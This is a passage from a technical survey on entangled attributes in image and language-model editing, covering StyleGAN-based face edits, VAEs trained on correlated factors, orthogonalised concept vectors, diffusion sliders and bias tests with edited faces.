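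The change in glasses can also be corrected using measured score changes instead of the cosine. In W, one step along the age direction raised the age score by 0.54 and the glasses score by 0.20. One step along the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.41 and the age score by 0.09. Subtracting 0.49 of a glasses step from each age step should therefore cancel the average change in the glasses score. The age score would still rise by 0.54 − 0.49 × 0.09 = 0.50, or 92% of the original effect. *InterFaceGAN* does not test this correction, which assumes that the effects add up and that a backward step undoes a forward one. Like projection, it would hold only on average.

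StyleGAN also lets a user change w at some layers but not others. When *InterFaceGAN* moved w only at layers 0 and 1, the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.23, and at layers 2 and 3 by 0.28. From layer 4 onwards, its effect was 0.01 or less. The age direction raised the age score by 0.20 at layers 2 and 3, by 0.23 at layers 4 and 5, and by 0.19 at layers 6 and 7. Ageing a face only at layers 4 to 7 should therefore keep much of the ageing effect and add few glasses. The published scores support this prediction but don't confirm it, because they give each direction's effect only on its own attribute.

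### StyleFlow

In *StyleFlow*, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed direction with an edit that depends on the face's attributes. They generated 10,000 faces with StyleGAN and described each by 17 numbers: nine for lighting and one each for gender, age, eyeglasses, facial hair, baldness, expression and two angles of head pose. They then trained a normalizing flow, a network that turns normally distributed noise into samples from another distribution and can also run backwards. Theirs takes a noise vector and a list of attributes a and outputs a code w typical of faces with those attributes. They trained it to make the codes of the 10,000 faces as probable as possible given each face's attributes.

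An edit has two steps. First, the flow runs backwards from the face's code w₀ with its current attributes a₀. This gives a noise vector that should represent everything about the face that the 17 numbers leave out. Then the flow runs forwards from that noise vector with the target attributes a₁:

w₁ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w₀, a₀), a₁)

To age a 20-year-old without glasses to 60, the user changes the age in the list, leaves the glasses entry unchanged, and runs the flow to find a code typical of 60-year-olds without glasses.

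A simple case relates this to the difference of means. Suppose that, for each list of attributes, the codes follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and a spread that is always the same. A flow that shifts the noise by μ(a) fits this exactly, and the edit becomes

w₁ = w₀ + μ(a₁) − μ(a₀)

This edit adds the difference between the average codes of old and young faces that match on glasses and on the other 15 numbers. The same within-group comparison removed the contamination in the toy model. If the flow were conditioned only on age, μ(60) would be the average over all 60-year-olds, including those with glasses, and the contamination would return. Abdal and colleagues saw this when they trained flows on single attributes. The flow for gender also changed age, and the flow for lighting also changed pose.

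The same type of edit varies in direction from face to face, with angles of up to 36 degrees between the vectors from w₀ to w₁. The paths were also curved, but Abdal and colleagues report that straight-line approximations still did better than the competing methods. The dependence on the starting face therefore seems to matter more than the curvature.

StyleFlow also restricts each edit to certain layers. Age edits change only layers 4 to 7, while adding glasses changes layers 0 to 5. This choice agrees well with the layer-by-layer scores in *InterFaceGAN*. It also makes it harder to tell why StyleFlow improves on the InterFaceGAN baseline, which had no such restriction.

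In one comparison, most of StyleFlow's improvement over InterFaceGAN in preserving identity came from its flow, and the rest from its layer restriction. Abdal and colleagues changed the lighting, pose and expression of each face in turn, then used a face recognition program to check whether the result still matched the original person. It did for 30% of the faces edited with InterFaceGAN, 90% with StyleFlow's flow alone and 95% with both the flow and the layer restriction. The similarity between the faces before and after editing was 0.895, 0.923 and 0.941, respectively.

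The order of edits matters when a later edit disturbs an earlier one. Reordering the edits changed the final pose by 10.18 on average for InterFaceGAN and 1.64 for StyleFlow. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for lighting (0.66 and 0.53) and facial hair (0.23 and 0.19). For expression edits on real photographs, they preserved identity about equally well, with similarities of 0.963 and 0.964.

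None of these measurements shows how often StyleFlow adds glasses when it makes a face older. Abdal and colleagues show convincing examples of age edits, but a user would have to count the glasses to find the rate. The training objective also doesn't guarantee that an edit preserves a particular person. A flow could shuffle the noise differently for each list of attributes and still make the training codes equally probable, so preserving the person depends on the network learning a smooth mapping. The method protects only the attributes on the list, whose 17 numbers don't cover hats or earrings, so these can still change with age.

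### Editing a single channel in StyleSpace

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for separate controls further inside the generator. At each layer, StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, converts w into style parameters, each scaling one channel of the layer's features. The largest version has 9,088 parameters of this kind, 6,048 for features and 3,040 for converting features to colours. Wu and colleagues call the space they form StyleSpace, or S. Each parameter is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in w plus a constant, so changing w generally changes all of them, whereas an edit in S can change just one.

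Wu and colleagues use 10 to 30 example faces to find the channel for an attribute such as grey hair. For each channel, they express the examples' values as standard deviations from the average over all generated faces. They then divide the absolute value of the mean of these normalized values by their standard deviation. A high ratio means the examples' values for that channel are unusual and consistent.

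This ranking partly protects against correlated attributes. If a channel encodes glasses as +1 or −1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, its mean among the examples is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87, giving a ratio of 0.58. A channel for the target is +1 for every example, so only noise limits its ratio. A difference of means would include both channels, but choosing only the top-ranked one leaves out the glasses channel. This works only if the generator has separate channels for the two attributes.

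Wu and colleagues inspected the 30 top-ranked channels for each of 26 attributes and found at least one single-channel control for 16 of them. Gender, black hair and grey hair each had exactly one. The other ten attributes had none, and these included "young", so the method has no single-channel control for age, the attribute whose direction in W also adds eyeglasses.

Wu and colleagues also scored the spaces from 0 to 1 on how far each coordinate captures at most one attribute. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. Attributes could be read almost as accurately from W (0.97) as from S (0.99). The comparison somewhat favours S because it examines individual coordinates. InterFaceGAN's directions combine all 512 coordinates of W, and a space could have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with its coordinates.

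To measure entanglement in the edits themselves, they proposed attribute dependency. They take images without the target attribute, edit them until a classifier's score for that attribute has changed by a set amount, and record how much the scores of other attributes change, in standard deviations. The average over the other attributes is the mean dependency, and the largest change is the maximum dependency. They compare methods at the same change in the target because a method could otherwise appear less entangled by barely editing the image.

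For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single channels had lower mean dependency than InterFaceGAN at every strength tested. In the pictures, InterFaceGAN added wrinkles along with grey hair, while the single channel changed only the hair. These results are good evidence for attributes that have their own channel, but they leave out age and glasses. Averaging over many attributes can also hide one large side effect, so maximum dependency is more informative for a problem like the glasses.

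To edit a real photograph, a user first has to find a code that reproduces it. Wu and colleagues got the closest reproduction by searching in S, but edits from those codes looked the least natural because the search can settle on combinations of parameters that the generator never produces by itself. Codes found in W gave the most natural edits but reproduced the photograph less closely.

### Edited faces in tests for bias

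Side effects matter most when someone draws conclusions from the edited images. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used StyleGAN2 to test programs that classify faces as male or female. Earlier tests on photographs of members of parliament had found the highest error rates for women with dark skin. But hair length and skin colour were correlated in those photographs, so those tests could not show which caused the errors. Changing one attribute of a generated face at a time should separate their effects, provided the edit changes only that attribute.

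The unadjusted directions did not meet this condition, since shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. If a classifier then labeled a face "male", the label might match what people saw. An auditor who still counted the face as female would record an error and attribute it to the change in hair length.

To limit this entanglement, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, because an image classifier could have confused some attributes with others. They then made each direction orthogonal to the boundaries of the other attributes, after which shortening the hair no longer visibly changed gender. Projection had failed for age and glasses in W, but it worked in StyleGAN2's intermediate space, probably because the hair and gender directions overlapped to begin with. The hair direction came from a regularised regression on relatively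 few faces, which tends to make a probe pick up more of the correlated attributes.

They generated eight versions of each of 1,000 starting faces, combining light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance. Because projection might not have removed every side effect, they had people rate all 8,000 images for these attributes and for age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and realism. The ratings replaced the intended values, so a face meant to be female that people saw as male counted as male. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous images, and later children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces. They then used a regression on the ratings to adjust for differences in the other attributes.

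Two classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues had trained made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs, as the commercial programs had in the earlier tests. On the generated faces, however, skin colour had no consistent effect once gender and hair length were held fixed. Women with shorter hair had higher error rates, while hair length made little difference for men. The study attributed errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. An engineer relying on the photographs might collect more pictures of dark-skinned women, whereas the results on generated faces suggest adding more pictures of women with short hair.

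This conclusion applies to the two classifiers tested, and it does not establish that the commercial programs are free of bias by skin colour. The adjustment also covers only attributes that people rated. Balakrishnan and colleagues later noticed that earrings, for which they had no ratings, might have influenced the classifiers. Beards and make-up remained strongly tied to gender even in the generated images.

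Face recognition is harder to test this way, because the edited face must still look like the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) again relied on human judgement, collecting 555,000 annotations for 48,000 pairs of generated faces. Annotators rated individual attributes and judged whether two images showed the same person, so the test did not have to assume that edits preserved identity.

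## Models trained on deliberately correlated factors

PGGAN and StyleGAN learned from photographs whose correlations nobody had chosen. Researchers have also trained smaller models on images in which they set the correlation between two attributes, to test whether correlated data alone makes a model store those attributes jointly.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models, most of them on images in which two attributes, or factors, were deliberately correlated. They used three image collections that list the value of every factor in each picture. In Shapes3D, which shows a simple object in a room, they correlated the object's size with the horizontal viewing angle (azimuth). In dSprites, a set of flat shapes, they correlated orientation with horizontal position. In MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, they correlated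 two of the arm's movements. They also used two more versions of Shapes3D, one correlating the object's colour with its size and the other correlating its colour with the azimuth.

With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a combination entered the training data with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A small σ keeps the two values close together. Träuble and colleagues used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, plus an uncorrelated version. For factors that vary continuously, these settings would give correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The middle correlation is similar to those between age, gender and glasses in PGGAN's faces, which range from 0.35 to 0.47.

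The models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that turns an image into a short code, ten numbers in this study, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, the prior, in which the ten numbers are independent. The study covered six VAE variants designed to give each factor its own number. Each variant was trained with six settings and five random starts per setting, giving 180 models for each dataset and correlation strength.

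### Why training favours an entangled code

Träuble and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows why independent latent numbers conflict with correlated factors. Let c be the true factors and z the latent numbers. The prior is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)···p(zₙ), but the distribution of the factors, p*(c), is not. The proposition assumes that some smooth, invertible map turns p*(c) into p(z). Under its definition, the latent numbers are disentangled if each depends on exactly one factor, which makes the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to c diagonal after reordering.

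Under these assumptions, only an entangled code can reach the best likelihood. A disentangled code would have a lower likelihood because, as with PGGAN, it would generate rare combinations too often, in this case large objects at small azimuths. Proposition 1 extends that linear argument to curved maps.

The penalty grows with the strength of the correlation. If the factors can be determined exactly from every image, the smallest possible loss for a disentangled code is the mutual information between the factors, which measures how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. For two normally distributed factors with correlation r, it equals −½·ln(1 − r²). That is 0.45 at r = 0.77, 0.09 at r = 0.40 and 0.01 at r = 0.16, so a weak correlation creates very little pressure towards entanglement.

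An entangled code in this sense can still keep the two factors apart. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation r. The code

z₁ = (c₁ + c₂) / √(2(1 + r))

z₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / √(2(1 − r))

consists of two independent numbers with variance 1, as the prior demands. Each number mixes both factors, but the pair determines c₁ and c₂ exactly. At r = 0.8, the directions that read the two factors have a cosine of 0.8. The projection fix turns the direction for c₁ into one that leaves c₂ alone, although the user has to move 1.67 times as far for the same change. Proposition 1 therefore predicts mixed coordinates, but it doesn't predict that the model loses the distinction.

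### What the models learned

The best-scoring model trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation learned something close to this sum and difference. One latent variable changed size and azimuth together, along the line of the correlation, and another changed them in opposite directions.

To measure the effect across all models, Träuble and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how heavily the trees relied on each latent number. Their entanglement score for a pair of factors is high when the trees rely heavily on the same latent numbers to predict both.

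| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The score rose with the correlation in all three collections, so correlated data is enough to entangle a code. The increase was almost fivefold in Shapes3D but only a quarter in MPI3D. On a second version of the score, based on mutual information, the two arm movements scored 0.49 even without any correlation, compared with 0.25 for the other pairs. Something besides the correlation must have made them hard to separate, perhaps that both move the same arm.

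Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength. Träuble and colleagues partly blame the averaging over all factors.

Träuble and colleagues also gave the best Shapes3D model images with combinations of size and azimuth that had practically no chance of appearing in its training data. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their codes extended the grid formed by the training codes. A model that had merged size and azimuth into one number could not have done this. The published examples come from the models with the best scores, so they don't show how often the others succeeded.

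### Repairing the code

If the factors are mixed but still present, a few labels should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues identified the two latent numbers that carried the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from them to the labels, and replaced the two numbers with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and azimuth fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15, about twice that of the other pairs.

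Linear regression was less suitable for colour, which has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and azimuth only from 0.25 to 0.20. All these scores concern reading the factors. Editing them would test steering more directly, and inverting the regression would give directions for doing so.

Paired images worked better and needed no labels. The two images in each pair differed in one factor, and the training method had to estimate which latent numbers they shared. Many models trained this way reached a perfect disentanglement score whatever the correlation, even when the pairs themselves followed it, so that an object's size changed only within the usual range for its azimuth. The pairs serve the same purpose as the matched pairs in the toy model.

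Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, trained models without labels or pairs. They argue that training should only require every combination of latent values to be possible, however rare. Their method forms every combination of the values that any two latent numbers take in a batch of images. It then penalizes the distance from the most isolated combination to the nearest actual code.

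On Shapes3D with one correlated pair, adding this penalty to a standard VAE variant raised the disentanglement score from 71.6 to 80.9 out of 100. On dSprites with one correlated pair, the score rose from 9.5 to only 19.7. When one factor in Shapes3D was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5, but the penalty without the independent prior reached only 46.2. An independent prior can therefore still be useful in practice, even though Proposition 1 shows that it favours entanglement.

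### Independence within each group

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, showed that training the representations of two correlated attributes to be independent makes matters worse. They split the code into one part per attribute, z₁ for s₁ and z₂ for s₂, and compared three training objectives. The first uses only the labels for both attributes, the second also makes z₁ and z₂ independent across all examples, and the third makes them independent only among examples that share the value of an attribute.

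The simplest example has two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 and a noisy measurement of each. The published results correspond to noise with a tenth of each attribute's variance. The table gives the weights for predicting an attribute from its own measurement and the other attribute's measurement, and the share of the variance the predictions explain.

| Objective | Weight on own measurement | Weight on other measurement | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
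|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independence | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With labels only, the solution is the least-squares probe from the toy model. This probe relies on the correlated attribute, which helps only while the correlation holds.

Forcing the two predictions to be independent gives each a negative weight on the other attribute's measurement, because they can only become uncorrelated if each subtracts part of the other attribute, which removes real information. Even without noise, two independent predictions of equal quality could each explain at most 80% of the variance here. Funke and colleagues prove more generally that independent codes for correlated attributes must lose information about at least one of them. If code z₁ completely determined attribute s₁ and code z₂ completely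 determined attribute s₂, then z₁ would contain information about s₂, and therefore about z₂, so the codes would not be independent.

Conditional independence avoids this conflict. In symbols, it requires

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

where I is the mutual information that remains once the attribute after the bar is known. Take age and glasses. Across all faces, a good age code does predict glasses. Among old faces alone, it should reveal nothing more about glasses. If part of the glasses signal has leaked into the age code, that code will differ between old faces with glasses and old faces without, and the condition fails. In the linear example, this costs one percentage point on the original data and makes performance independent of the correlation.

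For images, Funke and colleagues group examples that share an attribute value and swap parts of their codes within the group. A discriminator tries to tell swapped codes from real ones, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. They tested the method on CelebA photographs, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not (a correlation of 0.8). The table shows error rates for each group.

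| Objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If all four groups were equally large, these rates would average 23% for labels only, 22% for independence and 16% for conditional independence. The conditional method halves the error rate on men who don't smile, but it still misclassifies a quarter of these men and roughly doubles the error rate on the common groups. It also requires the researcher to know which correlation to remove, and the swapping works only for attributes with separate categories. The experiment tested encoders that read attributes, so it doesn't show whether a generator built on such a code would edit them separately.

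### From small models to large ones

Proposition 1 applies to models, such as PGGAN, that generate from a fixed distribution of independent numbers. It does not apply to StyleGAN's W or to a language model's activations, because training can shape their distributions. The coupled age direction in W therefore needs another explanation.

Experiments with small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, suggest that a model can represent attributes separately even when prompts can't control them separately. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained such models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and prompted them for small blue ones. Early in training, the models produced images closer to one of the combinations they had seen. Changing the models' internal representations could produce small blue circles much earlier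 in training than prompting could.

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures of two coloured shapes. They made two concepts always occur together, then gradually added pictures that contained only one of them. Prompting deteriorated quickly as the data got worse, but adding a steering vector often still produced the intended combination. Steering worked poorly when the training captions left out a concept. Because they optimized each vector on images of the target combination, their results show that a suitable vector often exists, but a difference of means from correlated examples might not produce it.

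Another difference is that language models probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The VAEs had ten dimensions for a handful of factors, which was enough to represent each factor separately. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) studied the effect of having too few dimensions by training small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, related words had similar directions. This overlap helps the network because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so each word can help reconstruct the other.

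The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalized large weights, as language model training usually does. In a simpler test with 12 correlated features, the directions became orthogonal once the network had 12 dimensions. These results suggest that correlated data leads to overlapping directions mainly when dimensions are limited or training penalizes large weights. Prieto and colleagues argue that this helps explain the clusters of related concepts in real language models.

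If they are right, balancing the examples used to find a steering direction will leave some of the overlap. Xenos and colleagues controlled the mix of topics in their steering examples, but they could not change the text their language model was trained on. Training would have to enforce conditional independence, but nobody has a complete list of the correlated concepts in a pretraining corpus.

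## Beard and necktie: concept directions trained to be orthogonal

In the CelebA photographs, neckties and beards both appear almost only in pictures of men, so directions computed separately for the two overlap. Adding the necktie direction to a portrait can therefore also add a mustache. CelebA, unlike a language model's training text, has labels for 40 attributes of every photograph. Erogullari and colleagues used these labels to find directions for all the attributes together while penalising overlap between them.

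### Concept activation vectors

The directions here are concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to relate a network's activations to concepts people understand. As *FastCAV* (2025) describes it, a researcher runs two sets of images through a trained network, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets at one layer then gives the vector. The vector can show how sensitive an image classifier's prediction is to the concept, for example whether a classifier for blond hair responds to lipstick. Correlated concepts make this test unreliable because, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out, a concept the model never used can look important if it correlates with one the model did use.

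Erogullari and colleagues started from the pattern, which points along the difference of means, rather than from classifier weights. They computed it at the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet18, two image classifiers they had trained to recognise blond hair. The CelebA vectors fell into two groups, one for attributes more common in women and one for attributes more common in men. Vectors in the same group pointed in similar directions, while the vectors for "mustache" and "makeup" pointed in roughly opposite directions.

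### The joint objective

To separate the vectors, Erogullari and colleagues minimise

L = L_CAV + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the ordinary fitting loss, which measures how poorly the vectors account for the activations given the labels. C has one row per concept. If every row has length 1, CCᵀ is the table of pairwise cosines, and the identity matrix I is the table for orthogonal vectors. The second term adds up the squared differences between the two tables. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 contributes 1.28, and a pair with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.02, so the largest overlaps account for most of the penalty.

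Only intermediate values of α are useful. At α = 0, the objective fits each vector separately and leaves the overlaps in place. At very large α, the fitting loss hardly matters, and almost any set of orthogonal vectors satisfies the objective, even random ones that represent no concept. Orthogonality alone is easy to achieve, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

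A researcher can also give chosen pairs of concepts a different weight by multiplying their entries in the difference table by a factor β. Because the loss squares the entries, β = 100 makes an overlap count 10,000 times as much. A value below 1 relaxes the constraint, which makes sense when two labels are related in meaning. For example, CelebA has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard", and an edit that adds a goatee should lower the score for "no beard". With equal weights, the objective penalises this overlap like any other.

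The joint objective differs from the projection fix in that it moves all the vectors. In the toy model, suppose the network stores neckties along u and beards along v, with u and v orthogonal, and the two attributes have correlation r. The difference of means is u + r·v for neckties and v + r·u for beards. Projecting the beard vector out of the necktie vector gives a multiple of

u − r·v

which overcorrects, because the beard vector itself contained some necktie. Adding a necktie would now remove part of a beard. The joint objective turns both vectors away from each other by the same angle, if moving either one costs the same, and they end up at exactly u and v. The recovery is only approximate if one attribute has a larger effect on the activations than the other.

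Projection does better if the overlap is in the model itself. Suppose the examples are balanced but u and v have a cosine of 0.5. The joint objective then turns each vector by 15 degrees, and the new necktie vector still has a cosine of 0.26 with v. If later layers detect beards along v, about half of the side effect remains, whereas projecting out v would remove it. So even when the adjusted vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other, they may not be orthogonal to the direction the model uses.

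### Orthogonality and classification scores

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with 50 classes and labelled body parts. For each type of beak, they gave 70% of the birds a matching tail and split the other 30% equally between two other tails.

The researchers measured a concept's orthogonality as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and the other concepts' vectors, so the best value is 1. They also computed the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the concept's vector than a random image without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

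Training the separately fitted vectors for 300 more rounds brought their orthogonality close to 1 for both networks on both datasets. The AUROC usually rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value. A separate test on CelebA with VGG16 started from random vectors and varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave nearly orthogonal vectors and a slightly higher AUROC than α = 0, while larger values reduced the AUROC sharply.

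An average over 39 other attributes can hide a large overlap, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 with one attribute and 0 with the rest would still score 0.98. Here the full table of cosines also came close to the identity matrix, so the improvement was not limited to the average. AUROC rose most for "pale skin", barely changed for "black hair" and fell most for "young". The drop for "young" may come from an overlap in meaning, because people judge age partly by grey hair and a receding hairline, which have their own labels.

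A preserved AUROC shows that a vector still detects its concept, but not that adding the vector changes only that concept. If the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs, a necktie vector that points partly towards beards can score higher because of the overlap, since a beard is evidence of a necktie. The AUROC is also unaffected by any component of the vector along which the activations never vary, because that component adds the same amount to every image's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Steering would still add that component to the activations.

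In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in the vision models CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They removed a concept by subtracting each activation's component along the concept's vector, then checked for collateral damage, meaning that a classifier did worse on images that never contained the concept. Among the linear methods, the support vector machine separated concepts especially well and produced especially orthogonal vectors. One might expect this from the toy model, where a probe picks up less of a correlated attribute than the difference of means does. Removing concepts with these vectors still caused collateral damage, often more than with vectors built from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many features, only a few of them active at once.

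Orthogonality did have one benefit on CelebA, where methods whose vectors overlapped less detected a concept more reliably after another was removed. But Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that ordinary classification scores are a poor substitute for measuring side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found a similar gap in language models, where steering with features from sparse autoencoders changed the intended concept but also significantly affected others.

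### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder so that they could see a vector's effect in generated images. This model compresses a picture into two codes, one for its content and one for fine random detail, and reconstructs the picture from both. They computed new vectors in this model, with and without the orthogonality loss, and added the "wearing necktie" vector to portraits at several strengths.

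Both vectors added a necktie. The separately fitted one also added a mustache and eyeglasses, while the orthogonal one mostly did not. The example pictures are direct evidence of what the edit changes, but there are only a few. Unlike *InterFaceGAN*, the study doesn't re-score edited faces, so the rate of unwanted mustaches is unknown. A fair count would also compare the vectors at equal necktie strength.

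For the removal test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people but only 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 classifier would learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also placed a white box in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. They then tested the classifier while subtracting its activations along the timestamp vector, using one set of photographs with a timestamp on every image and another with no timestamps or boxes.

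Without correction, the classifier did poorly on the timestamped set. Removing the separately fitted vector helped only slightly and significantly reduced accuracy on the clean set. The classifier did well on both sets with the orthogonal vector, trained for 500 rounds with α = 1 and β = 100.

The proportions suggest why the separately fitted vector did so much damage. Suppose that 15% of the people in the photographs are blond. Then about 93% of those with a timestamp are blond, compared with 10% of those without. If the timestamp (T), the box (B) and blond hair (H) each add a fixed vector to the activations, the difference of means is

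T + 0.4·B + 0.84·H

Subtracting activations along this vector also suppresses hair colour, which the classifier needs. Choosing all the examples from one class would remove much of the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a pattern vector otherwise mixes the unwanted concept with the real one. If the examples include only blond people, the term for H disappears, but 0.4·B remains. The orthogonality loss can reduce both terms because blond hair and the box have their own vectors in the set.

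The clean-set accuracy therefore answers the objection to AUROC for one other attribute, hair colour. It doesn't show whether removing the timestamp also changed the representation of glasses, for example, because the classifier's task doesn't depend on them. *ICON decomposition* objects more generally that orthogonalisation treats a symptom, pairwise entanglement, and leaves its root cause in place. The objection is fair in that the loss doesn't change how the network stores the concepts and can't protect a concept that has no label.

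### Attribute edits in diffusion models

Many current tools for editing generated images use sliders. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced them for text-to-image diffusion models. Each slider is a small trained addition to the model's weights, and the user can vary its strength. Steering in the strict sense leaves the weights unchanged, but sliders can have the same side effects.

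At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise ε in the unfinished picture x. An age slider learns to shift this prediction by the difference between the predictions for an old and a young person. Since that difference may also include race or gender, Gandikota and colleagues add a list P of attributes to preserve and train the slider towards

ε(x, person) + η·Σ [ε(x, old person with p) − ε(x, young person with p)]

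where the sum runs over every p in P and η sets the strength. Each p, such as the name of a race, appears in both prompts, so the pair differs only in age. These are the matched pairs of the toy model, written as prompts.

They tested this on 2,500 images. Interference is the share of images in which an age edit also changed the person's apparent race or gender. They measured the strength of the age edit by the change in CLIP score, which indicates how well an image matches a text.

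| Method | Change in CLIP score | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 3.93 | 0.10 |
| Without the preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| Without the limit on the size of the addition | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Combining prompts during generation | 3.14 | 0.38 |

Without the preserved attributes, the slider changed race or gender about as often as Prompt-to-Prompt and the combined prompts did, so most of its advantage in avoiding these changes comes from the matched prompts. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that some interference remains and that someone still has to choose which attributes to preserve. *Text Slider* (2025) keeps the list of preserved concepts but trains only the part of the model that encodes the prompt.

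Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *CompSlider*, trained one model to control 16 sliders together. They attribute entanglement to training images in which some combinations of attributes are more common than others. For example, how much people smile in these images varies with age. They therefore add random combinations of slider values during training. These combinations have no matching photographs, so a second network has to recover the differences between slider values from the model's output. It can do this only if each slider affects that output in a distinct way.

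To measure side effects, Zhu and colleagues moved one of five sliders (age and four emotions) and used a separate face classifier to check whether the scores for the other attributes changed. They changed in 14.0% of cases with CompSlider and 27.2% with Concept Sliders. Without its two additional training losses, CompSlider's rate was 36.7%, and with only the loss for random combinations it was 19.9%. The rest of the improvement came from the second loss, which keeps the picture similar when a slider moves slightly. CompSlider's sliders also covered a wider range than Concept Sliders did, so weaker edits don't explain its lower rate. However, the two methods used different image generators, and some emotions exclude each other, so a smile should lower the score for anger.

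The ranking can change with the measure. *CASL* (He, Xiong et al., 2026) divides the change in the target attribute's score by the average change in the other attributes' scores. For beards, its sparse autoencoder method had a ratio of 2.16, compared with 2.06 for the best existing editor and 0.92 for Concept Sliders. The small lead means little, because the ratios of both leading methods varied by more than 1 around their averages. Even at 2.16, the average side effect is almost half the size of the intended change. The low ratio for Concept Sliders may partly reflect the setting, since the experiments used diffusion models trained on specific image collections, not general text-to-image models.

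Other recent evaluations use general-purpose models to check attributes that have no classifier. *SliderEdit++* (2026) moves one slider, holds the others fixed and measures whether the pictures still match captions for the fixed attributes. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) asks a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about details that should stay the same, and records how much the probability of "yes" changes. A different model guides the edit, so an edit cannot score well merely by exploiting errors in the model that guided it.

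*Beyond Target Scores* (2026) applies such a test to edited chest X-rays, where a side effect could mislead a doctor. The edits were meant to add or remove pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the benchmark tracks 14 other properties of the image. Diffusion editors raised the effusion score but also changed the apparent condition of the heart or lung tissue. The changes were larger for findings more strongly associated with effusion in the data, much as the side effects in PGGAN followed the correlations between age, gender and glasses. The study proposes strengthening the effusion only while the other scores stay within set limits. Because this method constrains scores of the image instead of angles between directions, it can also catch side effects that arise in later layers, if they affect one of the 14 properties.

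## Sentiment steering that also changes the topic

Unlike CelebA, text datasets usually have labels for only one kind of attribute, so researchers cannot easily check which attributes occur together. The standard sentiment datasets are film or restaurant reviews, while the standard topic datasets are news reports. A model that learns sentiment from film reviews can also learn to write about films, so a request for cheerful sports news may produce praise for a movie.

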